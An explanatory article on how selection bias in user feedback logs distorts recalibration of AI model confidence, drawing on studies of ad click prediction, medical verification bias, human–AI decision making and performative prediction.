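Of the 500 answers in the log, 410 (82%) are right, compared with 70% of all answers. Across both topics, users check 410 of the 700 right answers and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, so the checking ratio is 1.95. This is close to the ratio of 2 in the running example, even though no user can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

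The 12 points follow from an identity in Somani and colleagues. The bias at a given confidence equals the covariance between correctness and being checked, divided by the share of answers checked. Here each topic's accuracy is 20 points from the average and its checking rate is 30 points from the average, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Dividing by the overall checking rate of 0.5 gives 0.12. The bias disappears if the topics are equally accurate or if users check them equally often. It changes sign if users check the less accurate topic more often. For example, if the two checking rates were swapped, only 58% of the checked answers would be right.

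Differences of this kind are likely when one assistant handles many tasks. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) contrasts factual questions, where users copy satisfying answers, with open dialogue, where they rarely copy anything even when satisfied. An operator who treats copying as a sign that an answer was checked would have many labels for factual questions and few for open dialogue. If the model is better at one than the other, a single recalibrator for both will be miscalibrated.

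The operator can repair this example because the log records the topic. A separate recalibrator for each topic would correctly give 0.9 and 0.5, and a later section shows how reweighting recovers the overall 70%. If the inputs are confidence and topic, the example is a covariate shift, meaning that the log has a different mix of inputs from the full set of answers, but the chance of being right for a given input is the same in both. If confidence is the only input, it is not a covariate shift, because an answer at that confidence is right 82% of the time in the log and 70% overall.

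Somani and colleagues tested the effect of such missing information on public data. They trained a model to predict clicks in Criteo's log of 16.5 million ad impressions, calibrated it, and then selected about a tenth of the items using a second model, trained to predict conversions such as purchases. When both models used the same features, selection shifted the gap between the actual and predicted click rates by less than one percentage point. When they withheld some features from the click model, favouring items with high conversion predictions raised the gap by 6.8 points, and favouring items with low ones lowered it by 7.7 points.

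The direction of the shift was harder to predict in a second dataset, of video recommendations. The gap shifted upwards whether selection favoured items the selecting model scored high or items it scored low, because the errors did not rise or fall steadily with that model's predictions. All the shifts in this dataset were below one point. Selection on a feature that the confidence doesn't account for may therefore cause a lot of miscalibration or very little, depending on how strongly the feature predicts both whether an answer is correct and whether it is checked.

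### Users who know things missing from the log

Splitting the log by topic no longer removes the bias if users can recognise wrong answers for themselves. The log-odds formula applies within each group of answers with the same logged features, so if the checking ratio within a topic is 2, the log-odds estimated from that topic's log are off by the full shift.

Suppose the two topics are still 90% and 50% right, but users check 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in both. The log then holds 380 answers on topic A, of which 360 are right, and 300 on topic B, of which 200 are right. Altogether 560 of 680 are right, or 82%, as before. An operator who suspects that the topics explain the error might fit a separate recalibrator to each. These would give 0.95 for topic A and 0.67 for topic B, an average of 0.81 over all 1,000 answers, of which 70% are right. Separate recalibrators removed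 the whole 12-point error in the previous example but remove less than 2 points here.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that standard methods could correct the bias if the analyst observed all the features that influenced the past decisions. With an assistant, the unrecorded features might include the user's memory of a similar bug or a document open in another window.

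Logging more features helps to the extent that they capture what users know. An operator who logs users' professions might find that specialists discard more answers in their own field, and profession would then explain that part of the selection. But the log would still not contain a specialist's judgement of a particular answer.

### Five kinds of selection in a simulation

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated these mechanisms in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, using a model they knew to be calibrated. They generated 10,000 cases with two random features each, and drew each outcome with a probability given by a logistic function of the features. The model was that same function, so its predictions were the true probabilities. They then hid some of the outcomes in five different ways and compared the model's performance on the visible outcomes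 with its performance on all of them.

One of their measures is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Another is the positive predictive value, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct.

| Which outcomes are visible | Accuracy | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
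| All cases | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Calibrated |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Calibrated |
| Mostly hard cases, near the decision boundary | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | Calibrated |
| Mostly easy cases, far from the boundary | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Calibrated |
| All negatives and half the positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 | Predictions look too high |
| All positives and half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Predictions look too low |

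The last two rows have checking ratios of ½ and 2, respectively. The log-odds formula also applies to the positive predictive value, because that too is a share of positives within a group chosen by the model's prediction. Starting from odds of 3 to 1, the formula gives 0.60 and 0.86, close to the simulated 0.61 and 0.86.

An operator who monitored only accuracy or AUROC would have raised a false alarm when selection depended on the features, because both measures changed a lot although calibration was fine. The operator would also have missed the apparent miscalibration when selection depended on the outcome, because neither measure changed. AUROC compares positives with negatives, so discarding half of either group at random leaves it unchanged. Accuracy stayed the same only because this model happened to be equally accurate on positives and negatives, as Corbin and colleagues point out.

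Feature-based selection left calibration intact in the simulation because the simulated model was perfectly specified. It used both features correctly, so every case with a prediction of 0.7 had a 70% chance of being positive, and it made no difference which of those cases stayed visible. Selecting on topic upset calibration in the two-topic example because the confidence does not reflect the topic, so answers with the same confidence have a 90% chance of being right in topic A and a 50% chance in topic B. A model that gave topic A a confidence of 0.9 and topic B a confidence of 0.5 would stay calibrated under the same selection.

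The simulation would have turned out differently if the model had used only one of the two features. Such a model can still be calibrated, by averaging over the missing feature. But keeping mostly hard cases would then select, at each prediction, the cases where the missing feature brings the true probability close to one half, so the model would look overconfident. Real models are surely closer to this one than to the perfect model, because a language model's raw confidence is a single number computed from its token probabilities or from the confidence it states, while users can see the whole answer, the question and their own circumstances.

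### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied the same problem, which they call verification bias, since at least 1983, when Begg and Greenes published a correction for it. A study of a diagnostic test needs a more definitive examination, such as a biopsy, to tell who has the disease, but doctors don't send every patient for one. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes verification bias as perhaps one of the earliest known types of performativity, in which a prediction affects the data later used to judge it.

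Prostate cancer screening is a typical case of selection by the score with no overlap, as in the extrapolation example. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of prostate-specific antigen is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Little is known about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

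A numerical example shows which measures suffer. Let 1,000 patients test positive and 1,000 test negative, and let doctors biopsy 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, looking at nothing but the test result:

| Test result | All patients: diseased / healthy | Biopsied patients: diseased / healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 600 / 400 | 480 / 320 |
| Negative | 100 / 900 | 10 / 90 |

Among biopsied patients, 60% of those who tested positive and 10% of those who tested negative have the disease, the same rates as among all patients. But the test's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients who test positive, appears to be 98% but is 86%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative, appears to be 22% but is 69%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that sensitivity is overestimated and specificity underestimated when only patients with a positive result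 get the definitive examination.

The Begg and Greenes method applies the rates among biopsied patients to the rest. Of the 900 negatives without a biopsy, 10% would be diseased, which restores the full total of 100, and the same step with the positives restores 600. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the method assumes the decision to verify depends only on the test result and is otherwise random. If doctors also consider the patient's history or symptoms, the predictive values, meaning the shares of diseased and healthy patients at each test result, become biased as well. A recalibrator depends on the predictive value, which in its case is the share of right answers at a given confidence.

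Selection by the test result distorts sensitivity and specificity, which worries doctors, but it leaves predictive values intact and is therefore often harmless for calibration. Selection by the disease itself leaves sensitivity and specificity intact but distorts predictive values, so it often harms calibration, as the last two rows of the simulation by Corbin and colleagues show.

de Groot and colleagues also discuss a related fault, in which different patients get different definitive examinations. A study of a quick test for elbow fractures X-rayed most patients who tested positive, but followed up most of those who tested negative by telephone. The researchers then treated both kinds of result as equivalent. After a correction based on 181 patients who tested negative and had an X-ray anyway, the share of negative results that were truly free of fracture fell below the 97% the test needed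 to be useful. A feedback log can mix verdicts in the same way. If a coding assistant's low-confidence fixes go through a full test suite and its high-confidence ones only have to run without an error message, the recalibrator will overrate the high-confidence fixes even if somebody checks every answer.

### Why a held-out part of the log cannot reveal the error

Operators normally test a recalibrator on labelled data they did not use for fitting, but in a feedback log those data have passed through the same selection as the fitting data. If an operator randomly splits the 640 checked answers of the running example into two halves, about 75% of each half will be right. A recalibrator fitted to one half changes 0.6 to 0.75, and testing it on the other half gives a calibration error close to zero, although the error over all 1,000 answers is 15 points.

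The held-out test also gives the wrong model a better score. On the checked answers, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.21 for the original confidence of 0.6 and 0.1875 for the recalibrated 0.75. Over all 1,000 answers, the original confidence scores better, at 0.24 compared with 0.2625 for the recalibrated one. Testing on new checked answers a month later would give the same result if users kept checking in the same way.

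Corbin and colleagues kept their model fixed, so the selection on outcomes showed up in their calibration plots. They warn that a model fitted to the visible outcomes might look well calibrated while overestimating or underestimating risk. An operator can see this bias only by comparing the log with confidences calibrated on other data, and even then cannot tell whether the model has drifted or the sample is skewed.

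Cross-validation can give the same false reassurance in medicine. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, describes a model trained on 551 children who had all had surgery. The researchers cross-validated it carefully, repeatedly fitting the model on one part of the data and testing it on another. But only children with a fairly clear diagnosis had gone to surgery, so no part of the data contained the doubtful cases where doctors would most want help.

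*Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies of thyroid nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland) it reviewed. Usually only patients who had surgery had a confirmed diagnosis, and cancer was probably more common among them than among patients whom doctors only monitored. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on surgical patients probably look better than they would in ordinary use.

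### Evidence from deployed systems

No published study appears to have fitted a recalibrator to a deployed language model's checked answers and then tested it on all the model's answers, including the discarded ones. The available studies each cover part of the question.

Morandi and Viswanathan study the most similar case, users' ratings of a language model. They cite a production system in which 34% of the rated answers were satisfactory, compared with an estimated 83% of all answers after correction. By the log-odds formula, that would mean unsatisfactory answers were more than nine times as likely as satisfactory ones to be rated. Both figures come from their earlier publication, and the 83% depends on the correction, so the figures are weak evidence for the exact size of the gap.

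In their own experiment, Morandi and Viswanathan used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and answers. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on the strength of the bias. But they assumed how users would behave, and they were estimating average quality rather than recalibrating a model's confidence.

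The best measurement of selection in a live system comes from Somani and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's ads. They had labels for whether an ad was relevant to a search, even if nobody saw the ad, so they could measure calibration before and after the filters that decide which ads enter the auction. After filtering, the relevance score's ECE rose from 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points in one region and from 1.9 to 8.1 in another, although the model had not changed.

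The researchers split the average error after filtering into three parts: error already present before the filter, error due to a different mix of scores, and error that arose among ads with similar scores. Almost all of it was the third kind, −7.5 points in one region and −7.0 in the other. The ads that got through were less relevant than their scores implied, so the ratio was below 1. The filters used information the score lacked, as users do when they know things that aren't in the log. An operator who learned only from the surviving ads would have concluded that the model was badly overconfident for all ads.

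Recalibration can also make calibration worse when no labels are missing. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied click-through rate (CTR) predictions using 40.4 million ad impressions from ten days in 2014, each with a record of whether the user clicked. Liu trained three models on each of two overlapping periods. Before each of the four days that followed a period, Liu refitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on six hours of recent data, for a total of 48 recalibrations. In three repetitions with different random seeds, between 14 and 17 of the 48 increased the calibration error.

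Recalibration cut the ECE by 61% in the best case, from 0.0098 to 0.0038, and raised it by 107% in the worst, from 0.0054 to 0.0112. In the worst case, the model had predicted too few clicks during the six hours used for fitting, so Platt scaling raised its predictions, but the next day the model was already predicting too many. The increase in ECE came from a difference between the two periods, not from a user's choice of what to check. These errors are also much smaller than the 15 points in the running example. In both problems, though, the recalibrator learned a correction from a sample that did not represent the cases it was applied to.

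The six-hour periods held between 620,000 and one million impressions, so small samples did not cause the harmful recalibrations. Excluding the first day after training, the number of harmful recalibrations fell from 13–17 out of 36 with six hours of data to 3–5 with twelve hours, then rose to 9–11 with twenty-four. A small sample from varied conditions was more useful than a large one from a narrow range. When Liu thinned the twelve hours of data to no more than a single hour's worth, the sample still gave 88% of the improvement that the full twelve hours gave over one hour.

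Liu then looked for a warning sign that an operator could use in advance, and tried recalibrating only when the error in the fitting data was above a threshold. On the second training period, this rule did no better than always using isotonic regression and worse than always using Platt scaling. The error in the fitting data was only weakly correlated with the error on the next day (about 0.39).

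## Does it matter if confidence is wrong only for discarded answers?

An operator could accept everything in the previous section and still see no reason to change the recalibrator. In the running example, recalibrating on the log raises a confidence of 0.6 to 0.75, and 75% of the answers users act on are right. The new confidence is too high for the other 360 answers, but users discarded those, so nobody relied on it. If confidence exists to tell people how far to trust the answers they use, the log samples exactly the answers that matter, and there is no bias to correct.

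### Calibrating only the accepted cases

Some researchers aim for this kind of calibration by design. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, add a selector to a model, which decides for each case whether to accept or reject the model's confidence. They call the pair selectively calibrated if, among accepted cases with confidence *p*, a share *p* turn out positive:

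P(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *p*, accepted) = *p*

The main example is predicting lung cancer from a CT scan. Most patients with a 30% risk never develop cancer, so a system that predicts "no cancer" for them is usually right, but their doctors would want to know about the 30%. The selector therefore accepts patients whose outcome is uncertain and rejects those for whom the model's confidence is unreliable. The operator sets a minimum share of cases to accept. Across several image tasks, the selector reduced calibration error by 18–25% compared with simpler rules, such as rejecting the least confident cases.

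In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train the selector and the recalibrator together, since a single temperature may not suit every group of cases. For a simple model with a group of outliers, they prove that neither selection nor temperature scaling alone can remove all the calibration error, but the two together can. The selector rejects the outliers, and the temperature then fits the rest. On microscope images of cells, the ECE was 0.308 without correction, 0.055 with temperature scaling, and 0.039 with both trained together, averaged over acceptance rates from 50% to 100%. Average accuracy fell from 27% to 22%, because the selector tended to reject the more confident cases, which were also more often right.

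Somani and colleagues provide the best practical evidence for the operator's view. They fitted isotonic regression to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the pre-auction filters. In a 20-day live test, this cut the ECE after filtering from about 8 percentage points to 3.1 in one region and 2.3 in the other. The quality thresholds then removed more irrelevant ads, and the click-through rate rose by 1–2%. They advise calibrating scores where they are used rather than where the model produces them.

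In all these systems, selection happens before the confidence is used, but an assistant's users see the confidence first and then use it, along with their own judgement, to decide which answers to act on.

### Counting the user's judgement twice

Suppose users in the running example act on answers that look good to them, and that 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones look good. A good impression then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If a user sees the correct confidence of 0.6 on a good-looking answer, doubling the odds from 1.5 to 3 gives 0.75, which is the true share of good-looking answers that are right. If the model shows 0.75 instead, the user doubles the odds from 3 to 6 and gets 0.86. This is too high because it counts users' judgement twice, once through the log and once through this user's own impression.

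A bad impression divides the odds by three, because 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones look bad:

| | True share right | User's belief if shown 0.6 | User's belief if shown 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer looks good | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Answer looks bad | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The error therefore affects the answers people rely on. A user who tests any answer they are less than 80% sure of would skip the test for good-looking answers, a quarter of which are wrong. A user who acts on any answer with at least an even chance of being right would also start using bad-looking answers that were previously discarded.

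Users also differ in skill, and 0.75 reflects the average user's judgement. If a beginner can't tell good answers from bad and acts on all of them, only 60% will be right.

Evidence suggests that people combine information this way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who adds test results to a recommendation that already accounts for them. The overlap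 has a different cause with a feedback log, but the arithmetic is the same.

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which can offset double counting. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, and estimated that they gave the AI's information only 0.285 times the weight a rational person would.

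Suppose users in the running example multiply the log-odds of the displayed confidence by 0.285 before adding their own impression. If the correct confidence is 0.6, recalibrating on the log raises it to 0.75. For a good-looking answer, users then reach 0.73, which is closer to the true 0.75 than the 0.69 they would reach from a display of 0.6. But if the correct confidence is 0.3, recalibrating raises it to 0.46, and for a good-looking answer they reach 0.66 instead of 0.61, when the truth is 0.46. The users' error and the recalibration error offset each other at some confidence levels and add up at others, so an operator can't count on one to fix the other.

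Correct confidence over all answers does not guarantee good decisions either. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) explain that people who use only a calibrated confidence decide best by acting whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold. They prove that people who also have their own information may be unable to reach the best decisions if they always trust higher confidence more. They propose calibrating separately at each level of the user's own confidence. In the running example, the assistant would first ask the user whether the answer looks good, then display 0.75 if it does or 0.33 if it doesn't, but the log supplies only the 0.75.

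Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the remedy on 703 people, who guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. The remedy raised the share of best possible guesses by about two percentage points, a small gain for a product that would have to question users before showing them each confidence value.

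### Decisions that apply to every answer

Many systems use confidence to decide, before a user sees an answer, whether to withhold it, send it to a human, or act on it automatically. They also make this decision for answers that users would have discarded.

Suppose an operator lets a coding agent apply any fix with a confidence of at least 0.7. At the correct confidence of 0.6, the agent would apply none of the 1,000 fixes in the running example. At the recalibrated 0.75, it applies them all, and the operator expects 250 failures but gets 400. Users would have discarded 240 of the wrong fixes, but no user reviews them here. The "no surprises" guarantee that Gopalan and colleagues describe doesn't help, because the confidence is calibrated for the answers users act on rather than for all the fixes the agent applies.

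Choosing a threshold also requires information about answers on both sides of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that estimates an upper bound on the error rate among the answers the system would return at each possible threshold. It then picks the threshold that returns the most answers within the operator's error limit. If the only labelled answers were those that had passed users' own screening, the estimated error rate would be too low.

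In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told language models what they would gain or lose by answering or abstaining. The researchers then made the models give a best guess for every question the models had declined. Without those guesses, the researchers could not have distinguished well-chosen abstentions from indiscriminate refusals.

Routing has the same requirement. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out which X-rays should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Most were best left to either the AI or the radiologist alone. This calculation required a verdict on every case. Hospital records could not provide one because doctors order follow-up tests selectively, so the researchers had five specialists assess all 324 patients.

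### Right answers lost to low confidence

A log that over-represents wrong answers causes a different kind of harm. Recalibrating on the complaints log described earlier lowered a correct confidence of 0.6 to 0.2. Users who see 0.2 will probably discard many answers they could have used. Nobody relies on those answers, but that is because the stated confidence is too low.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this effect with 126 people who had to name the city in a photograph. Each person guessed, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average displayed confidence differed between three groups:

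| Average confidence shown | Adoption rate of AI advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 |

Showing a confidence 10 points too low reduced accuracy about as much as showing one 10 points too high. Only 29% of the participants shown the low confidence noticed that the AI was underconfident.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues gives little reason to expect that an operator can solve the problem by telling users what the number means, for example that it applies only to answers people acted on. They told another 126 participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted its predictions less, and their final results did not improve significantly.

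### Calibrated overall, wrong for the selected answers

The operator is right that confidence calibrated over all answers can be wrong for the selected ones. This happens when users know things the model does not. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) studies another cause, maximization bias, which requires only noise in the model's predictions.

In one example, two ads each have a true click rate of 0.5. A model predicts either 0.6 or 0.4 for each ad, independently and with equal probability, so its predictions are correct on average. The system then shows the ad with the higher prediction. At least one ad gets 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, although its true rate is still 0.5. An assistant that drafted two answers and showed the one with the higher confidence could overstate its accuracy in the same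 way.

Fan and colleagues define calibration as the average prediction divided by the average outcome. Requiring this ratio to be 1 is a weaker condition than the one used so far. The model in their example has a ratio of 1 over all ads but is not calibrated at each score, because ads predicted at 0.6 are clicked only half the time. A recalibrator fitted to all ads would change both 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and remove the bias. Fitting one is harder in practice, because the labelled ads are those that won earlier auctions, while the system has to choose from a much wider range.

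The researchers tested this on 15 million records from a public advertising dataset. Clicks were rarer in the test set than in the training data. The uncorrected model overestimated clicks by 3.2% among the 2% of ads with the highest predictions, and by 3.9% among the top 10%. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and two binning methods reduced these errors to between 1.6% and 2.3%.

Their remedy pulls predictions towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy they are:

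1. Train the model twice with different random seeds.
2. Run both copies on a sample of candidate ads, which need no labels, and convert the predictions to log-odds.
3. Measure the variance of the log-odds across ads, and the variance between the two copies' log-odds for the same ad.
4. Calculate λ = 1 − (variance between copies / variance across ads).
5. Replace each log-odds *z* with λ*z* + (1 − λ) × the average log-odds.

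For example, if the variance is 1 across ads and 0.1 between copies, λ is 0.9. With an average log-odds of −1, a prediction of 0.88 (log-odds 2) falls to 0.85 (log-odds 1.7). The order of the ads stays the same, so the system still chooses the same ones.

On its own, this method turned the overestimates of 3.2% and 3.9% into underestimates of about 0.4% and 0.5%, although the results varied considerably between runs. Combining it with the ordinary recalibrators left overestimates of 0.9% to 1.6%, and each combination did better than the recalibrator alone.

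The method would not correct the running example because it assumes that the training and test data differ only by covariate shift, and it measures only the noise that differs between training runs. Two copies of a model could both output 0.75 because they learned from the same selected log. Training a large language model twice would also be expensive.

### Which answers should the confidence describe?

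When users can recognise some wrong answers, no single number is correct both for all answers at a given raw confidence and for those users act on. The operator has to choose according to what the number is for:

| Use of the confidence | Answers it should describe | Correct value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users decide whether to act | All answers shown | 0.60 |
| Withholding, routing or automatic action | All answers the rule applies to | 0.60 |
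| Display after users have given their own impression | Answers with the same confidence and impression | 0.75 or 0.33 |
| Estimating errors in work users have accepted | Answers users acted on | 0.75 |

The operator's argument holds for the last use. In the running example, the operator can count the errors that got into users' work directly from the log, where 160 of the 640 answers that users acted on were wrong. The first two uses are the usual reasons for attaching a confidence to an answer, and for these the operator also needs to know how often the discarded answers are right.

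## What happens when the recalibrated confidence changes what gets checked next?

Operators usually fit a recalibrator to the log, deploy it, and refit it when more feedback has come in. By then users have seen the corrected confidence, and some have used it to decide which answers to act on, so the first recalibrator affects which answers appear in the second log.

The displayed confidence can change which answers users check, and sometimes it can also change the outcome. It can't change whether a factual answer, such as the date of a treaty, is right. But it can change whether a medical prediction comes true. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a high predicted risk that leads to early treatment, which then prevents the disease. Similarly, a developer who sees a low confidence may repair a faulty code change before merging it, and a log that records only the final test result will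 then count the assistant's answer as right.

If the displayed confidence affects only which labels the operator sees, each answer is right or wrong regardless of the number shown, and a grader could find out which. If the displayed confidence also affects outcomes, the share of answers at raw confidence 0.6 that turn out right depends on the number users see.

### Refitting while the checking ratio stays constant

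Suppose the running example repeats every month with 1,000 new answers, 600 of them right. After the first month, the recalibrator raises 0.6 to 0.75. In the second month, users see 0.75 and perhaps check more answers, say all the right ones and half the wrong ones. The new log has 600 right answers and 200 wrong ones, so 75% of the checked answers are again right, and the refitted recalibrator again turns 0.6 into 0.75.

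The error doesn't grow, because each refit starts from the raw confidence, which the display has not changed. As long as the checking ratio stays at 2, the log-odds are too high by log 2 in every round.

The error would grow if the operator applied the same correction more than once. Suppose Platt scaling has learned to add log 2 to the log-odds of the raw confidence, which doubles the odds. If a software mistake repeatedly feeds the corrected confidence back in, 0.60 becomes 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. Fitting a new recalibrator to the displayed confidence would not cause this, because 75% of the checked answers displayed at 0.75 are right and the new recalibrator would leave that confidence unchanged.

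### What changes the checking ratio

The ratio will probably change if users combine the displayed confidence with their own good or bad impression of each answer, as in the previous section. Suppose all users treat the displayed confidence as accurate, adjust it by their impression, and act on any answer they then think is at least 50% likely to be right. When the displayed confidence is 0.6, they check only the answers that look good to them, and the accuracy in the log is 0.75.

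When the operator displays 0.75, bad-looking answers reach 0.5, so users act on everything. The checking ratio falls to 1, and the new log gives the correct 60%. The operator refits and displays 0.6, and users go back to discarding bad-looking answers. The displayed confidence then keeps alternating between 0.6 and 0.75.

Pooling the labels from every month would stop the alternation, but the displayed confidence would settle at the wrong value. The first two logs together contain 1,080 right answers out of 1,640, or 66%. When the model displays 0.66, users discard the answers that look bad, so each later month adds 480 right answers out of 640 and the pooled share rises slowly towards 75%.

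Real users have different thresholds, so the share of answers they act on rises gradually with confidence. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, users act on 75% of the answers they consider 75% likely to be right and 33% of those they consider 33% likely. Starting from 0.6, the monthly refits give 0.667, 0.659 and 0.660, and stay at 0.66. That is closer to the truth than 0.75, because users who trust a higher confidence also check more of the bad-looking answers. But it is still 6 points too high, and the error is no longer visible in the log, because the displayed confidence of 0.66 matches the 66% of checked answers that are right.

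### Why underestimates persist

In these examples new labels arrive every month. A more lasting error can arise when a low confidence stops the labels altogether.

Suppose 70% of the answers in a bin are right. Users act on and check every answer displayed with a confidence of 0.6 or more and ignore the rest, so the checking ratio is 1 whenever there are labels. The operator refits by histogram binning after the first ten labels. There is a 15% chance that five or fewer of the ten are right, which would set the bin's confidence to 0.5 or lower. If that happens, users stop acting on these answers, and no labels arrive to correct the estimate.

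There is also a 15% chance that nine or ten of the ten answers are right, which puts the bin's estimate at 0.9 or more. This error is just as large, but users keep checking, so the next hundred labels will bring the estimate back to about 0.7.

If the operator refits after every ten labels, using all the labels so far, the chance that the bin has stopped receiving labels is 20% by the second refit and 22% by the third. Most of the risk comes early, when the estimate rests on few labels. If the operator waited for 50 labels before the first refit, the chance of that refit giving an estimate below 0.6 would drop to 5%.

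Researchers who study learning call this the hot stove effect. A learner who avoids whatever seems bad corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If many bins are all 70% right, and each collects plenty of labels unless its first ten put it below the threshold, the final estimates average 0.66. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when a low estimate reduces the number of new observations without stopping them. For example, if each low bin received ten more labels, the average would be 0.68.

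These odds change when right and wrong answers are checked at different rates. With a checking ratio of 2, 82% of the checked answers in the bin are right, and the chance that five or fewer of the first ten are right falls to 2%. With a ratio of ½, as when most of the log comes from complaints, only 54% are right and the chance rises to 53%. In that case, waiting for more labels makes the problem worse, because the estimate settles below 0.6.

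Lenders face the same problem. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) notes that wrongful rejections persist because the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, whereas it can correct wrongful acceptances when borrowers default. One remedy, called optimism, is to raise the scores of uncertain applicants so that the lender accepts them and learns the outcome. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) explains that if a model never scores anyone below the true model, it will never reject a good applicant. For optimism to work, the overestimates must also shrink as data arrive, and in the meantime the lender makes more bad loans. An operator who inflated the displayed confidence for the same reason would mislead users. Random audits could supply the missing labels without changing the display.

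The asymmetry reverses if only doubtful answers get checked, as in the invoice example, where the reviewer reads only answers with a confidence below 2/3. If 60% of the answers in a bin are right, there is a 38% chance that at least seven of the first ten checked are right, which raises the bin's confidence to 0.7 or more. The company then stops reviewing these answers, and the 40% that are wrong go through unchecked.

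Operators can make the problem worse by using the model's own predictions in place of the missing outcomes. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) simulates a bank that blocks suspicious accounts and so never learns whether they were fraudulent. Later models were trained on the blocked accounts as if all of them were confirmed frauds. The bank believed that its model wrongly flagged 5% of honest customers, but the real rate was much higher because the test data counted earlier false alarms as frauds.

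### Stable and optimal predictions

Performative prediction is the general theory of predictions that change the data they are later judged on. For example, when a navigation app recommends the fastest road to everyone leaving a concert, that road fills up and is no longer the fastest. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors introduced the theory in 2020, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work since then.

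The theory describes such reactions with a distribution map *D*. For each model θ, *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once the model is in use. The loss of a model θ on the data that another model φ brings about is

*J*(φ, θ) = average of ℓ(*X*, *Y*, θ) over *D*(φ)

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so refitting on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if *J*(θ, θ), its loss on the data it produces, is no higher than any other model's loss on the data that other model would produce.

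The stable and optimal models can be quite different. Suppose an assistant proposes plans for large software changes, and teams put more effort into plans displayed with higher confidence. A plan displayed at confidence *p* succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The stable confidence is 0.6, which is calibrated because 60% of the plans displayed at 0.6 succeed. Its Brier score is 0.24. If the assistant displayed 1.0 for every plan, 80% would succeed and the Brier score would be 0.20, the lowest possible, so the optimal prediction is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

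Repeated risk minimization means fitting a model, deploying it, collecting the new data and fitting again. An operator who starts by displaying 0.9 in this example would refit to 0.75, then 0.675, then 0.6375, and so on towards 0.6. The theorem from the 2020 paper says that this process converges to a unique stable model if

εβ / γ < 1

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data distribution shifts when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is the average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ / γ. In the software example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

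Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any one of the three assumptions fails. The users who all acted at an even chance are an example. Their behaviour jumps when the display reaches 0.75, so no finite ε describes it, and the refits alternate without end.

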